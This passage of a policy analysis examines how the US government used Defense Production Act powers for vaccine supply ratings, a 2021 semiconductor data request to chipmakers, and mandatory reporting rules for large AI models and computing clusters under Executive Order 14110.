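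The harm spread beyond medicine in at least one case. Syringes and fire hoses both use resin, and storms in Texas and Louisiana had severely reduced its production. Agencies met several times to make sure hospitals and firefighters could both get enough.

### Paying suppliers to expand

More bags and filters would have eased all these conflicts, but suppliers had reason to be cautious about expanding. Demand for some specialized inputs would fall once the pandemic ended, leaving new production lines idle. Bown argues that the price limit on rated orders may also have reduced suppliers' incentive to add capacity, if the price was too low and they expected the limit to last.

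The argument is reasonable, but the price rule did not stop all investment. MilliporeSigma announced a $47 million expansion in December 2020, and Pall announced a $114 million expansion the next month. Suppliers might have expanded sooner or further if they could have raised prices, though higher prices would also have favored whichever vaccine maker had the most money.

The government did pay for some expansion. In 2020 it funded makers of vials, syringes and needles, which are fairly standard products. That October it also signed a $32 million rated contract with Cytiva to make more culture media, mixer bags and bioreactors. Officials called Cytiva the primary supplier to many of the vaccine companies they worked with. The contract was worth less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $18 billion in 2020 contracts for the six vaccines.

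Bown thinks that Cytiva probably needed more, but that officials could not have known where all the shortages would appear. Nobody had made mRNA vaccines on a commercial scale before, so the later shortage of lipids was hard to predict. The government may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until the company's rated contract in December.

### The Serum Institute's complaint

Foreign vaccine makers used many of the same suppliers but had no US ratings for their orders. The best-known complaint came from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. It was already making AstraZeneca's vaccine and had agreed to make about 1 billion doses of Novavax's in 2021.

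Adar Poonawalla, chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, first raised the problem at a World Bank event in early March. According to Money9, he said the Defense Production Act had a "sub-clause" preventing exports of materials that American vaccine makers needed. *Indian vaccine maker asks US to ease export curbs* (Ghosal, 2021) reported that he asked President Biden on Twitter on April 16 to lift the "embargo". The main items he named were bags and filters. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought culture media and single-use tubing might run short too.

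The act's priority rules contain no such clause. Bown calls the accusation of an export ban factually incorrect and cites evidence that the United States was exporting vaccine supplies to the Serum Institute and other Indian manufacturers. FEMA's export limits did cover certain syringes and needles, but Poonawalla was complaining about other goods.

In the official US reply, HHS told GAO that the act only put US government contracts for American production first. HHS said the main cause of the shortages was unprecedented demand, as manufacturers everywhere tried to make vaccine for more than 7 billion people.

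A rating can still have much the same effect as an export ban when supplies are short enough. In the earlier example, three American vaccine makers with ratings ordered 150 bags from a supplier that could make only 100 a month. An Indian factory without a rating would get none that month, even though exporting bags to it would be legal. Unlike a rating, a ban would also stop the supplier from exporting any bags left over. HHS could therefore be right that global demand caused the shortage, even if Poonawalla is also right that American policy made his company bear more of it.

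How much vaccine the Serum Institute lost is uncertain. According to The Tatva's *Amid vaccine shortage, SII CEO Adar Poonawalla request POTUS*, Poonawalla estimated that from April the company's stockpile of Novavax doses would be half what it could have been. If the company had planned to make its billion doses at an even rate, the loss would be about 40 million doses a month. But no independent figures support the estimate, and Bown points out that any foreign plant that missed its delivery promises could conveniently blame the act.

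The complaint was also mainly about Novavax. In an interview that Fortune (2021) described, Poonawalla did not say whether output of AstraZeneca's vaccine had suffered. The Serum Institute made 40 percent more doses of that vaccine in 2021 than American plants made of all COVID-19 vaccines combined, so the ratings evidently did not severely limit its production.

The American ratings may have worked against Novavax's vaccine, which they were meant to support. Novavax had a US rating for its American production, but its chief executive was among those who complained that foreign plants could not get supplies. The United States received no Novavax doses for public use in 2021. Some of the bags and filters reserved for Novavax's American contractors might have produced more useful doses in India.

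The US government began working with India on supplies in April 2021, after Poonawalla's appeal, and sent inputs to the Serum Institute that spring. On June 4 it removed the ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, which Bown attributes partly to the political trouble abroad. The removal also gave the three vaccines the FDA had authorized a clear advantage over the other three for the first time, about nine months after the first vaccine makers received ratings.

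### American output compared with Europe and India

The United States was the first country outside China to make 100 million doses available, in February 2021, and had more than 250 million by the end of April. But the European Union's production passed the cumulative American total in May, and India's did in June.

| Producer | Approximate doses supplied by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Over 2.5 billion |
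| India | 1.6 billion |
| United States | 1 billion |

Bown takes these figures from the data company Airfinity. They count doses delivered to countries, so they only estimate production. They are consistent with the federal program helping American plants start early, but much of that help was money paid before the vaccines had been shown to work. Bown (2023) later judged that the United States had come closest to implementing the new kinds of policy for speeding up vaccine production.

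The same contracts may have limited later growth. They gave the US government all the initial doses made in the United States, and companies did not know when they could start exporting. Bown argues that this encouraged Pfizer and Moderna to expand mainly in Europe. The government's claim on the doses caused this problem, which would have existed even without priority ratings for inputs.

The government also did not use its purchasing power to make American plants much larger once its own needs were nearly met. In July 2021 it ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX, the international program for sharing vaccines, but apparently did not require Pfizer to add capacity. In November, officials said they had given the African Union "our place in line" for Moderna doses. This got vaccine to Africa sooner by making the United States wait, without adding to the total supply.

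Bown does not estimate how many doses the ratings added in the United States or subtracted elsewhere, and says researchers would need detailed data on inputs and output to do so.

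## The 2021 demand for chip supply data and how firms answered

During the chip shortage, carmakers and members of Congress urged the Biden administration to use the Defense Production Act. The administration never placed rated orders to move chips to carmakers, although military contracts kept their usual ratings. The Department of Commerce asked companies for data and warned that it might use the act's industrial survey power if they refused.

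### Why the government did not redirect chips

On February 24, 2021, Senators Rubio and Coons (2021) wrote to President Biden asking him to invoke the act, which they called a fast and appropriate response. They cited idled car plants, but mainly wanted the government to encourage American companies to keep chip production in the country, or require it if necessary. Keeping production in the country would not have given carmakers more chips within months.

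The carmakers' main public request also concerned future factories. *In call with CEOs, Biden doubles down on a $50 billion plan* (Leonard, Laing and Wingrove, 2021) described a proposal by the American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Under the proposal, at least 25 percent of any federal money for chip factories would go to plants that committed at least 25 percent of their capacity to automotive-grade chips. If each dollar bought the same capacity everywhere, this would have guaranteed carmakers only about 6 percent of the subsidized capacity.

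Carmakers also talked to the White House about using the act to get chips sooner. A senior official said that moving chips to carmakers "would result in fewer chips for others", such as makers of laptops and pacemakers (Shalal, Hunnicutt and Shepardson, 2021, *Facing chips shortage, Biden may shelve blunt tool used in COVID fight*). Many people in the car industry privately doubted that the government could or would use the act this way.

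They had good reason to doubt it, because American factories had only about 12 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, and an American priority rating has no clear legal force in a factory in Taiwan. The three largest contract chipmakers, which make chips that other companies design, were all foreign. In the second quarter of 2021, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 52.9 percent of the contract chipmaking market, South Korea's Samsung 17.3 percent and Taiwan's United Microelectronics 7.2 percent, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021).

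The factories were also full, and making a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced processes, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American chipmakers' trade group. Even if a factory had started on a rated order the same day, the wafers would have taken about three months, and the chips would still have needed packaging and testing. The only quicker way to fill the order was to divert chips already in production or in stock for other customers.

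Officials would also have had to link ordinary passenger cars to a national defense program, as every rating requires, and then trace chips through distributors, which handle about half of the industry's sales.

By early May, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was trying to persuade TSMC and other Taiwanese companies to put American carmakers' needs first, ABS-CBN News reported. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, replied that many countries had asked for help and that TSMC had to follow commercial norms, according to Just Auto.

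This effort angered other American chip buyers. Three trade groups, representing makers of electrical equipment, home appliances and air conditioners, wrote to Raimondo that they were "dismayed" (Shepardson, 2021, *Auto sector urges U.S. Congress to help fund its computer chip needs*). A month earlier, the White House had privately told chipmakers that it would not support special treatment for one industry. A binding order would probably have caused more friction than this request for priority did.

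### What the Commerce Department asked

Collecting better information was a less divisive goal, but companies had resisted that too. According to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs Invoking Defense Law to Get Chip-Supply Data* (2021), Raimondo's staff had tried for months to learn how companies allocated chips, and many companies had refused to hand over business data. Suppliers suspected some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed, while customers complained that suppliers offered half of what they had promised.

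On September 23, 2021, Raimondo and Brian Deese, the director of the National Economic Council, held the administration's third White House meeting with chip companies and their customers. The next day, Commerce published the *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021) from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and industrial surveys.

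The notice gave companies 45 days, until November 8, to answer. It contained 26 questions, 13 for producers and their suppliers and 13 for buyers. The table shows the main subjects.

| Subject | Producers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and sales | Products with the largest backlog, and last month's sales of each | Purchases in 2019 and 2021, and average monthly orders |
| Business partners | Top three customers for each product, and their shares of its sales | Share of orders bought through distributors |
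| Lead times | 2019 and current, for each stage of production | 2019 and current |
| Inventory | Typical and current days of finished, unfinished and incoming stock | Days of stock in 2019 and currently |
| Unmet demand | Ratio of orders received to orders billed over three years | Purchases expected in the next six months, and purchases wanted if supply were unlimited |
| Effects of the shortage | How the firm divides scarce supply, and whether it will add capacity | Production delayed or suspended, and deliveries that suppliers promised and then withdrew |

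The notice invited companies anywhere in the world to respond. It asked producers to name their main customers but did not ask buyers to list their suppliers, so officials who wanted to trace orders between companies depended mostly on the customer names that producers gave.

### What was voluntary

Companies did not have to answer the notice, and it set no penalty for failing to respond or for leaving questions blank. Companies that did answer had to use the bureau's form so that officials could combine the data. The notice cited Biden's February order on supply chains as its background and did not mention the Defense Production Act.

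Raimondo made the threat herself. "I don't want to have to do anything compulsory," she told Bloomberg on September 23, but she said companies would leave her no choice if they did not comply. In October a department spokesperson said the use of compulsion would depend on how many companies responded and how good their data was. Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021) reported that Intel, General Motors, the German chipmaker Infineon and South Korea's SK Hynix had by then indicated they would be very forthcoming.

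Within days of the notice, the law firm King & Spalding advised clients in *Biden Administration Continues Taking Action to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chains* (2021) to strongly consider answering, particularly because the government might make answers compulsory. The firm also presented the request as a chance to influence policy.

A company could file a confidential version of its answers, along with its reasons and legal authority for keeping them secret. It also had to file a public version without the confidential material. The bureau promised to protect the confidential version from disclosure.

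### The power behind the threat

Bloomberg noted that Raimondo had not explained how she would use the act, but section 705 was the obvious way to demand the data. The section, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person", inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The government can therefore question even a company that has no rated contract.

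Before the government uses the power, a competent authority must define the purpose and scope of the inquiry. Officials must also be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition was probably met during the chip shortage. Even the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members accounted for nearly all of the American chip industry's revenue, had no figures for companies' inventories or for the ratio of orders to billings.

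If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with maximum penalties of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for breaking the priority rules.

Section 705 also bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

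The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued procedures for using this power in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), and it tells companies that receive these surveys that they must respond. A 2025 BIS notice lists typical subjects, such as supply chains, finances and production, and describes a general clearance that lets the bureau collect data sooner. Raimondo was therefore threatening to use an established procedure, although using it against the largest foreign chipmakers would have been much more contentious than an ordinary survey.

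Shepardson (2022) reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices* that the government could compel foreign chip companies with American operations to answer. Section 705 lets a federal court act where a company "is found or resides or transacts business", and Samsung, for example, had a chip plant in Texas. A supplier with no business in the United States would be much harder to compel.

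Even a company with an American plant could have fought a subpoena. The records might be at its headquarters in Asia and concern foreign customers, and contracts or local law might forbid disclosure. The company could also have argued that chips made in Taiwan for a Japanese phone maker had nothing to do with the American industrial base. Commerce published its results without testing these arguments in court.

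A mandatory request might have made disclosure easier for some companies, because confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires. Section 707 would also have shielded them from customers' claims, although a foreign court might not honor that protection. Because Commerce kept its request voluntary, companies that answered had a weaker defense if a customer sued, which gave them a good legal reason to withhold customer data.

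### Objections from Taiwan, South Korea and the industry

The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Taiwanese legislators asked whether the United States could force TSMC to hand over its customer list, inventory figures and production plans. A government council answered that the request was voluntary and that companies could decide whether a question conflicted with their confidentiality agreements. The economy ministry said Taiwan respected American law but would help companies facing "unreasonable demands", according to Reuters' *Taiwan, on chip information request, says respects US laws* (2021).

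TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company would "definitely not leak" sensitive information, especially about customers (Cheng, *TSMC Weighs Response To U.S. Call For Supply Chain Disclosures*, 2021). Wang, the economy minister, raised the risk of leaks with the American Institute in Taiwan, which serves as the US embassy there, according to AmCham Taiwan's *The Rundown* (2021). The institute's director, Sandra Oudkirk, said US officials had met the heads of local chip companies and had "excellent safeguards" for company data (The Japan Times, 2021).

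South Korea objected at a higher level. Its trade minister told the US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, that the request was huge in scope and included trade secrets. Its finance minister then took the companies' concerns to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. Park (2021) reported in *Finance minister joins gov't efforts to voice concerns over US pressure* that the finance minister suggested using an existing channel between the two governments instead of the survey. By late October, the industry minister had told parliament that companies would submit only what their contracts and Korean law allowed.

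Korean companies had a particular reason for caution. Samsung and SK Hynix are the world's largest makers of memory chips, and many devices can use the same memory design, so a buyer that learned a supplier's prices and stock levels could bargain harder or switch to a competitor. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a source who said memory makers therefore had much more to lose from a leak than companies making chips to order.

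The 2021 shortage, however, mostly affected made-to-order chips, and memory was in sufficient supply. Commerce was asking memory makers to take a large commercial risk for data that would have done little to explain why car plants had stopped. It might have met less resistance if it had asked memory makers for less data than it asked of the companies making the scarce chips.

Foreign chipmakers faced pressure from Chinese customers and critics as well as from Washington. A Korean analyst warned that giving Washington information about Chinese customers could create geopolitical risks. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* described attacks on TSMC in state media and on social networks, though one industry analyst called the company's filing standard practice.

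The Semiconductor Industry Association, speaking for American and foreign companies, objected more broadly. It doubted that the data would help Commerce understand the supply chain or solve the shortage, and it was "extremely concerned" that the government might use the data to allocate chips. It argued that a sudden change in demand, not misallocation, had caused the shortage.

The association's members had an obvious interest in keeping officials out of their sales decisions, but its fear was plausible. Raimondo had spent the spring pressing TSMC to favor carmakers, so a company had reason to worry that an honest answer about who got its chips would help the government change who got them.

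### What the companies filed

By November 8, every major chip producer had promised to comply. Raimondo told Bloomberg that she had called their chief executives over the previous two weeks. She hoped not to have to use the act but said "we will if we need to".

Their filings left out much of what she had asked for. The table draws on reports by Caixin, Bloomberg, and Lee and Yang, as well as Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) and The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021).

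| Company | Form of the response | Known omissions |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | One public form and two confidential documents | Customer-specific information throughout; inventories and bottlenecks from the public form |
| Samsung | Entirely confidential | Customer information |
| SK Hynix | Partly public, partly confidential | Names of customers |
| ASE (Taiwan) | Public form, mostly blank, with a confidential data sheet | Most answers in the public form |
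| Tower Semiconductor (Israel) | Public form describing customers only by industry | Customer names, backlog details, product attributes and the past month's sales |

Commerce received more information than the public filings show. TSMC's public form gave little beyond revenue and each chip type's share of production, but its confidential documents may have included inventory figures. Asia Economy's *If Necessary, Use the Defense Production Act* found that Infineon also disclosed little publicly and sent confidential documents that appeared to discuss changes in the car chip market and shortages at its customers.

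TSMC and Samsung said they had not disclosed customer information, even to the government. Samsung cited its contracts and said it had consulted the Commerce Department first. According to Hankyoreh, the department had compromised by letting companies group their data into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile".

That concession made it much harder to detect excessive ordering. Suppose a carmaker needs 100,000 microcontrollers, the small chips that control parts of a car. Fearing a shortfall, it orders 100,000 from each of three suppliers and plans to cancel whatever it does not need. If all three suppliers name their customers, officials can see that one carmaker placed all three orders and ask how many chips it needs. If each supplier reports only 100,000 chips for "automotive", officials cannot distinguish these orders from those of three carmakers that each need 100,000.

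Buyers' own answers could fill part of the gap, because Commerce asked them what they had ordered and what they expected to receive. But a company that had ordered too much had little reason to admit it, and officials could not check its answer against a supplier's list.

By the day of the deadline, Caixin counted 23 companies with filings on the government's public website. Commerce eventually reported more than 150 responses, so most either arrived close to or after the deadline or were slow to appear on the website. The responses came from "nearly" every major producer, which suggests that at least one company that had promised to comply did not. Raimondo declined to say which companies had not responded.

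### The January 2022 findings

Commerce published its results on January 25, 2022, 123 days after the notice. Companies took the first 45 days to answer, and the department took the other 78 to analyze the data and prepare its report.

The main findings were that median demand had risen by up to 17 percent since 2019 and that buyers' inventories had fallen from 40 days to less than five. Besides the lack of factory capacity, respondents cited shortages of materials and of assembly, testing and packaging capacity. They did not expect the shortage to end within six months.

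The Department of Commerce also classified the scarcest kinds of chips by node, a label in nanometers for a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers generally mean newer technology, and the most advanced factories in 2021 were making 5-nanometer chips.

| Type of chip | Typical uses | Examples of scarce nodes, in nanometers |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Cars and medical devices | 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 |
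| Analog | Power management, image sensors and radio | 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 |
| Optoelectronic | Sensors and switches | 65, 110 and 180 |

This list was among the most useful results because officials needed to know which older production lines were short of capacity. A new factory for 5-nanometer processors would not directly relieve a shortage of 180-nanometer microcontrollers. The published list did not include the size of the shortage at each node or the factories that made those chips.

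The department was less careful when it publicized the results, and made the shortage look more uniform than its report supported. The report limited the 17 percent and five-day figures to chips that buyers had singled out, but the department's press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, applied them to chips in general. Raimondo's summary, published by the department as *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*, also put the rise in demand at "as much as 20%" without explaining the difference from 17 percent.

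### What was new, and whether anyone was hoarding

Much of the general picture was already public. The report took its figures on factory utilization and capital spending from the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the carmakers' chip shortage was obvious. But the buyers' inventory figures and the list of scarce nodes also showed officials how little delay buyers could absorb and where to look for additional supply. The association therefore went too far in doubting that Commerce would learn anything from the exercise, especially since the association had no inventory data of its own.

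Raimondo mainly wanted to know whether companies were hoarding chips. In January she said the survey showed no evidence of it, according to Shepardson. The inventory figures support this for the scarcest chips, because a company with less than five days' supply does not have a large stockpile.

But a median does not show whether a few companies hold large stockpiles, and companies that were hoarding had a reason not to respond. Inventory figures also do not show duplicate orders, because undelivered chips are not in the buyer's stock. Customer names could have exposed such orders, but major producers had withheld them. The survey thus made widespread stockpiling of the scarcest chips look unlikely, but it could not confirm or refute the complaint that customers were ordering two or three times what they needed.

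### What the government did with the results

The Commerce Department planned to meet companies to discuss the scarce nodes and to question those that had given incomplete answers. It also shared its findings with foreign governments. Some companies had reported unusually high prices for chips sold through brokers, so Commerce said it would look into those prices. Bloomberg's *Biden Team Says Global Chip Shortage to Stretch Through 2022* (2022) pointed out that the report did not name the companies Commerce suspected of price gouging or the chips involved.

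Most visibly, the Commerce Department presented the results as proof that Congress should approve $52 billion for domestic chip production. The Senate had already backed the money in June 2021, before the department sent out its questions, so the results gave supporters another argument for a bill that already had considerable support. Congress approved the money in July 2022.

Other measures that Commerce listed as progress did not depend on the survey's results either. General Motors announced partnerships with seven chip producers in November 2021, and Ford announced one with GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, before the report came out. Officials had announced the early alert system for factory closures in September, along with the data request. Meetings between the government and industry may have encouraged the partnerships.

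There is also no good evidence that the data request helped end the shortage. The Department of Commerce did not estimate how many chips reached buyers sooner because of it. Its report concluded that private companies were best placed to deal with the immediate shortage. Bloomberg read this as close to an admission that the government was powerless to fix it.

Chipmakers were already expanding before they answered the department's questions. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that between September 2020 and August 2021, monthly sales of chips designed for cars passed their previous record, set in 2018. By its count, the industry had also added capacity for 545,000 wafers a month since early 2020. The association wanted to show that its members were helping to relieve the shortage, but its figures are consistent with the department's account of factories running at very high rates.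 More production and weaker demand would have eased the shortage even if no company had supplied data.

Better information might still have helped slightly. For example, a producer that learned car plants had only a few days' stock of one chip might have prioritized that chip over another. But the published results don't show any delivery that changed in this way.

### Whether the threat worked

The timing suggests that the threat worked. Companies had resisted informal requests for months, but within about six weeks of Raimondo mentioning the act, all the major producers had promised to respond. The bureau's experience with compulsory surveys made the threat believable, and Raimondo got this participation without issuing a subpoena.

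At the same time, companies received a specific list of questions, a deadline and a way to submit data confidentially. Raimondo called their chief executives, and the department relaxed its demand for customer details. Many companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Carmakers wanted more chips, while Intel, TSMC and Samsung were planning American factories and hoping for federal subsidies. A chipmaker asking for public money would probably have been reluctant to ignore the Commerce Secretary even without the act.

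The threat probably persuaded some reluctant companies to respond, particularly foreign ones whose governments had objected. It had less effect on what they disclosed. TSMC and Samsung withheld customer information, and Commerce accepted incomplete filings from other companies too. In January Raimondo said the department "didn't really get what we needed" in a few cases. She repeated that it could use its legal authority but planned to approach those companies one by one.

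Commerce had reasons not to go further. A subpoena fight with TSMC or Samsung could have lasted longer than the shortage and damaged relations with Taiwan or South Korea while the United States was asking both for help. The department already had enough information to describe the main bottlenecks. Customer names would have helped it investigate duplicate orders but would not have added factory capacity.

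The delay did more harm than the missing names. The White House first met with chip companies on April 12, 2021, and Commerce published its results 288 days later. In 2021, carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected. If the department had sent out its questions the day after that meeting and worked at the same pace, it could have published the results in mid-August. A compulsory survey might have gotten fuller answers, but companies would still have needed time to gather the data and officials time to analyze it. Starting earlier would probably have saved more time than issuing subpoenas.

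The survey also did not give the government a lasting picture of where American companies got their older chips. Two years after publishing the results, Commerce planned another survey, to launch in January 2024, on how companies in critical American industries obtained these chips and how much they relied on Chinese factories (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces Industrial Base Survey of American Semiconductor Supply Chain*).

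## Required reports on AI models and computing clusters

In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent AI developers a mandatory survey, using the industrial survey power that Raimondo had only threatened to use on chip companies in 2021. The department was acting on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the largest AI models and from anyone who held a large computing cluster, a group of networked machines that can work together on one task.

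### What the order required

Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of models, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held each model's weights (the numerical parameters it learns in training), and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and any safety measures the developer had taken

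Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies' reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself, exploit software flaws, influence events or help people make biological weapons.

Cluster holders had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This was the more useful part for emergency planning, because a government must know who has computing capacity before it can direct it. The requirement covered individuals and other organizations as well as companies, so it could have applied to a university.

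The order also required Commerce to propose rules for American cloud providers under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

### The thresholds and their units

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its abilities. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many subjects, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Those abilities are hard to check before a model exists, so the order set temporary thresholds based on computing power and let Commerce revise them. Commerce proposed some changes in its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024.

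| Threshold | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| The same, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Maximum speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Network linking the machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
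| Location of the machines | A single data center | No such condition |

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The model threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, while the cluster threshold applies to the number the machines could perform each second. The network condition, set in gigabits (billions of bits) per second, excludes machines with slow links, which are poorly suited to training one large model together.

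At its full theoretical speed, a cluster at the threshold would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of that speed, for example, the run would take 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could train a reportable model within weeks.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so by that measure about 50,000 would be enough. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified which speed to use.

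The proposed rule would count a combined multiplication and addition, the basic step in training, as two operations. Owners would not count the extra speed that some chips get from "sparsity", which means skipping calculations with zeros.

Neither version would have given a complete count of a company's computing power. A company with ten separate clusters just below the threshold would have had nothing to report, even though it had almost ten times the computing power of a company with one cluster just above the threshold.

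### What Commerce collected in January 2024

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the compulsory survey on January 26, 2024, which was 88 days after the order. The bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, and asked them for the information listed in the order.

The department did not say in its later notice how many companies it had surveyed or what they had answered. Some omissions were to be expected, because the answers were confidential. It is unclear whether the bureau surveyed companies that owned large clusters but only rented them to others, so the survey may have missed some important holders of compute.

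### What the proposed rule would have added

The proposed rule would have made this one-time survey a quarterly requirement. A company would have had to email the bureau by the 15th of January, April, July and October about any training run or new cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The threshold for models depended only on the number of operations, so a company could not have avoided the first notice by arguing that its model was not dangerous.

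The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The subjects listed for these questions closely followed the order's requirements for models: training, weights, red-team results, and other safety and security matters. The list omitted the location and capacity of clusters, although the order required reports on both, but it was not exhaustive, so the bureau could have added them. The list also omitted who was using a cluster and how much of it was idle, which officials would need to know before moving capacity from one user to another.

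The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It would not have covered a foreign company's cluster abroad, and it might not have covered one owned by an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range given that it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. The department may have kept the estimate vague to protect confidential answers, or the bureau may have been unsure how the new definitions would apply.

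### How the design differed from the 2021 chip request

| | Chip request, 2021 | AI survey, January 2024 | Proposed AI rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with a threat of compulsion | Compulsory | Compulsory once final |
| Number of firms | More than 150 responses | Not published | Estimated at 0 to 15 |
| Frequency | Once | Once | Every quarter |
| Emergency under way? | Yes, a worldwide chip shortage | No | No |

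The AI rule would have been much easier to run because it would have covered at most 15 American-based companies, rather than a long chain of producers and buyers. The bureau could have read every answer closely, and it would have had a clear right to demand corrections.

The first answers would not have arrived much faster than the chip companies' did in 2021. The proposed time limits add up to 51 days, not counting the bureau's own work, while the chip companies had 45 days to respond. But quarterly reporting would have given officials recent answers before an emergency began. Those answers could be several months old, though the six-month plans would help update them.

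However, the AI reports were harder to defend politically without an emergency. Raimondo could point to idle car plants when she asked chipmakers for data, but Commerce had to justify the AI reports by what models might do later. Companies also had more reason to ask why Commerce needed the reports so often.

### Objections to the burden and the thresholds

Commerce took comments until October 11, 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) supported the aims of the order but warned of significant operational burdens on developers.

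Commerce expected the new respondents to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one employee. Agencies can underestimate the time required, and security and legal reviews would add to it. But even several times as many hours would be a small burden for a company that could afford a cluster of this size.

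Annual reports would also have left a large gap. With a six-month planning period, a company could start planning a cluster or training run after one report and finish it before the next. The Chamber's proposal would have been more reasonable if companies also had to notify the bureau promptly when they crossed a threshold.

Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Such thresholds are a flawed way to classify models because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. They make more sense for clusters, where the government wants to measure computing power itself.

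Some commenters wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at AI companies, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. A registry could have exposed a company with ten clusters just below the threshold, but someone would have had to update it as owners moved and resold chips.

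### Whether a survey power can support a permanent duty

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, counted the order among recent overreaches in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The legal argument is that section 705 lets the government study an industry, and a study normally ends. A permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter looks more like regulation of AI, which Congress had not clearly authorized.

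Commerce quoted the text of section 705 in its answer in the Federal Register. The department argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so it needed an "ongoing assessment" of which American models the defense industry could obtain and safely rely on. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, defended the rule by saying it built on the bureau's long history of industrial surveys, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024).

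Commerce had the better argument about whether it could require repeated reports, because the law expressly mentions regulations and reports and does not limit companies to answering once. The bureau's past surveys support Commerce less, since an ordinary survey serves a particular study rather than a permanent reporting system.

It was harder to say whether the reports concerned industrial capacity. Questions about who owns large clusters and where they are resemble the bureau's questions to other industries about their factories. Red-team tests for biological weapons have less to do with industrial capacity, although Commerce argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies using the kinds of models being tested. A rule limited to clusters would probably have been easier to defend in court.

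### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to require the reports. The comment period on the proposed rule had closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce appears neither to have formally withdrawn the proposal nor to have issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

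The revocation did not change section 705, the 2012 order that delegates it to Commerce, or the bureau's general survey regulations. Commerce could therefore send AI companies another compulsory survey without a new executive order. To revive the quarterly rule, it would at least have to rewrite the proposal, which cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority.

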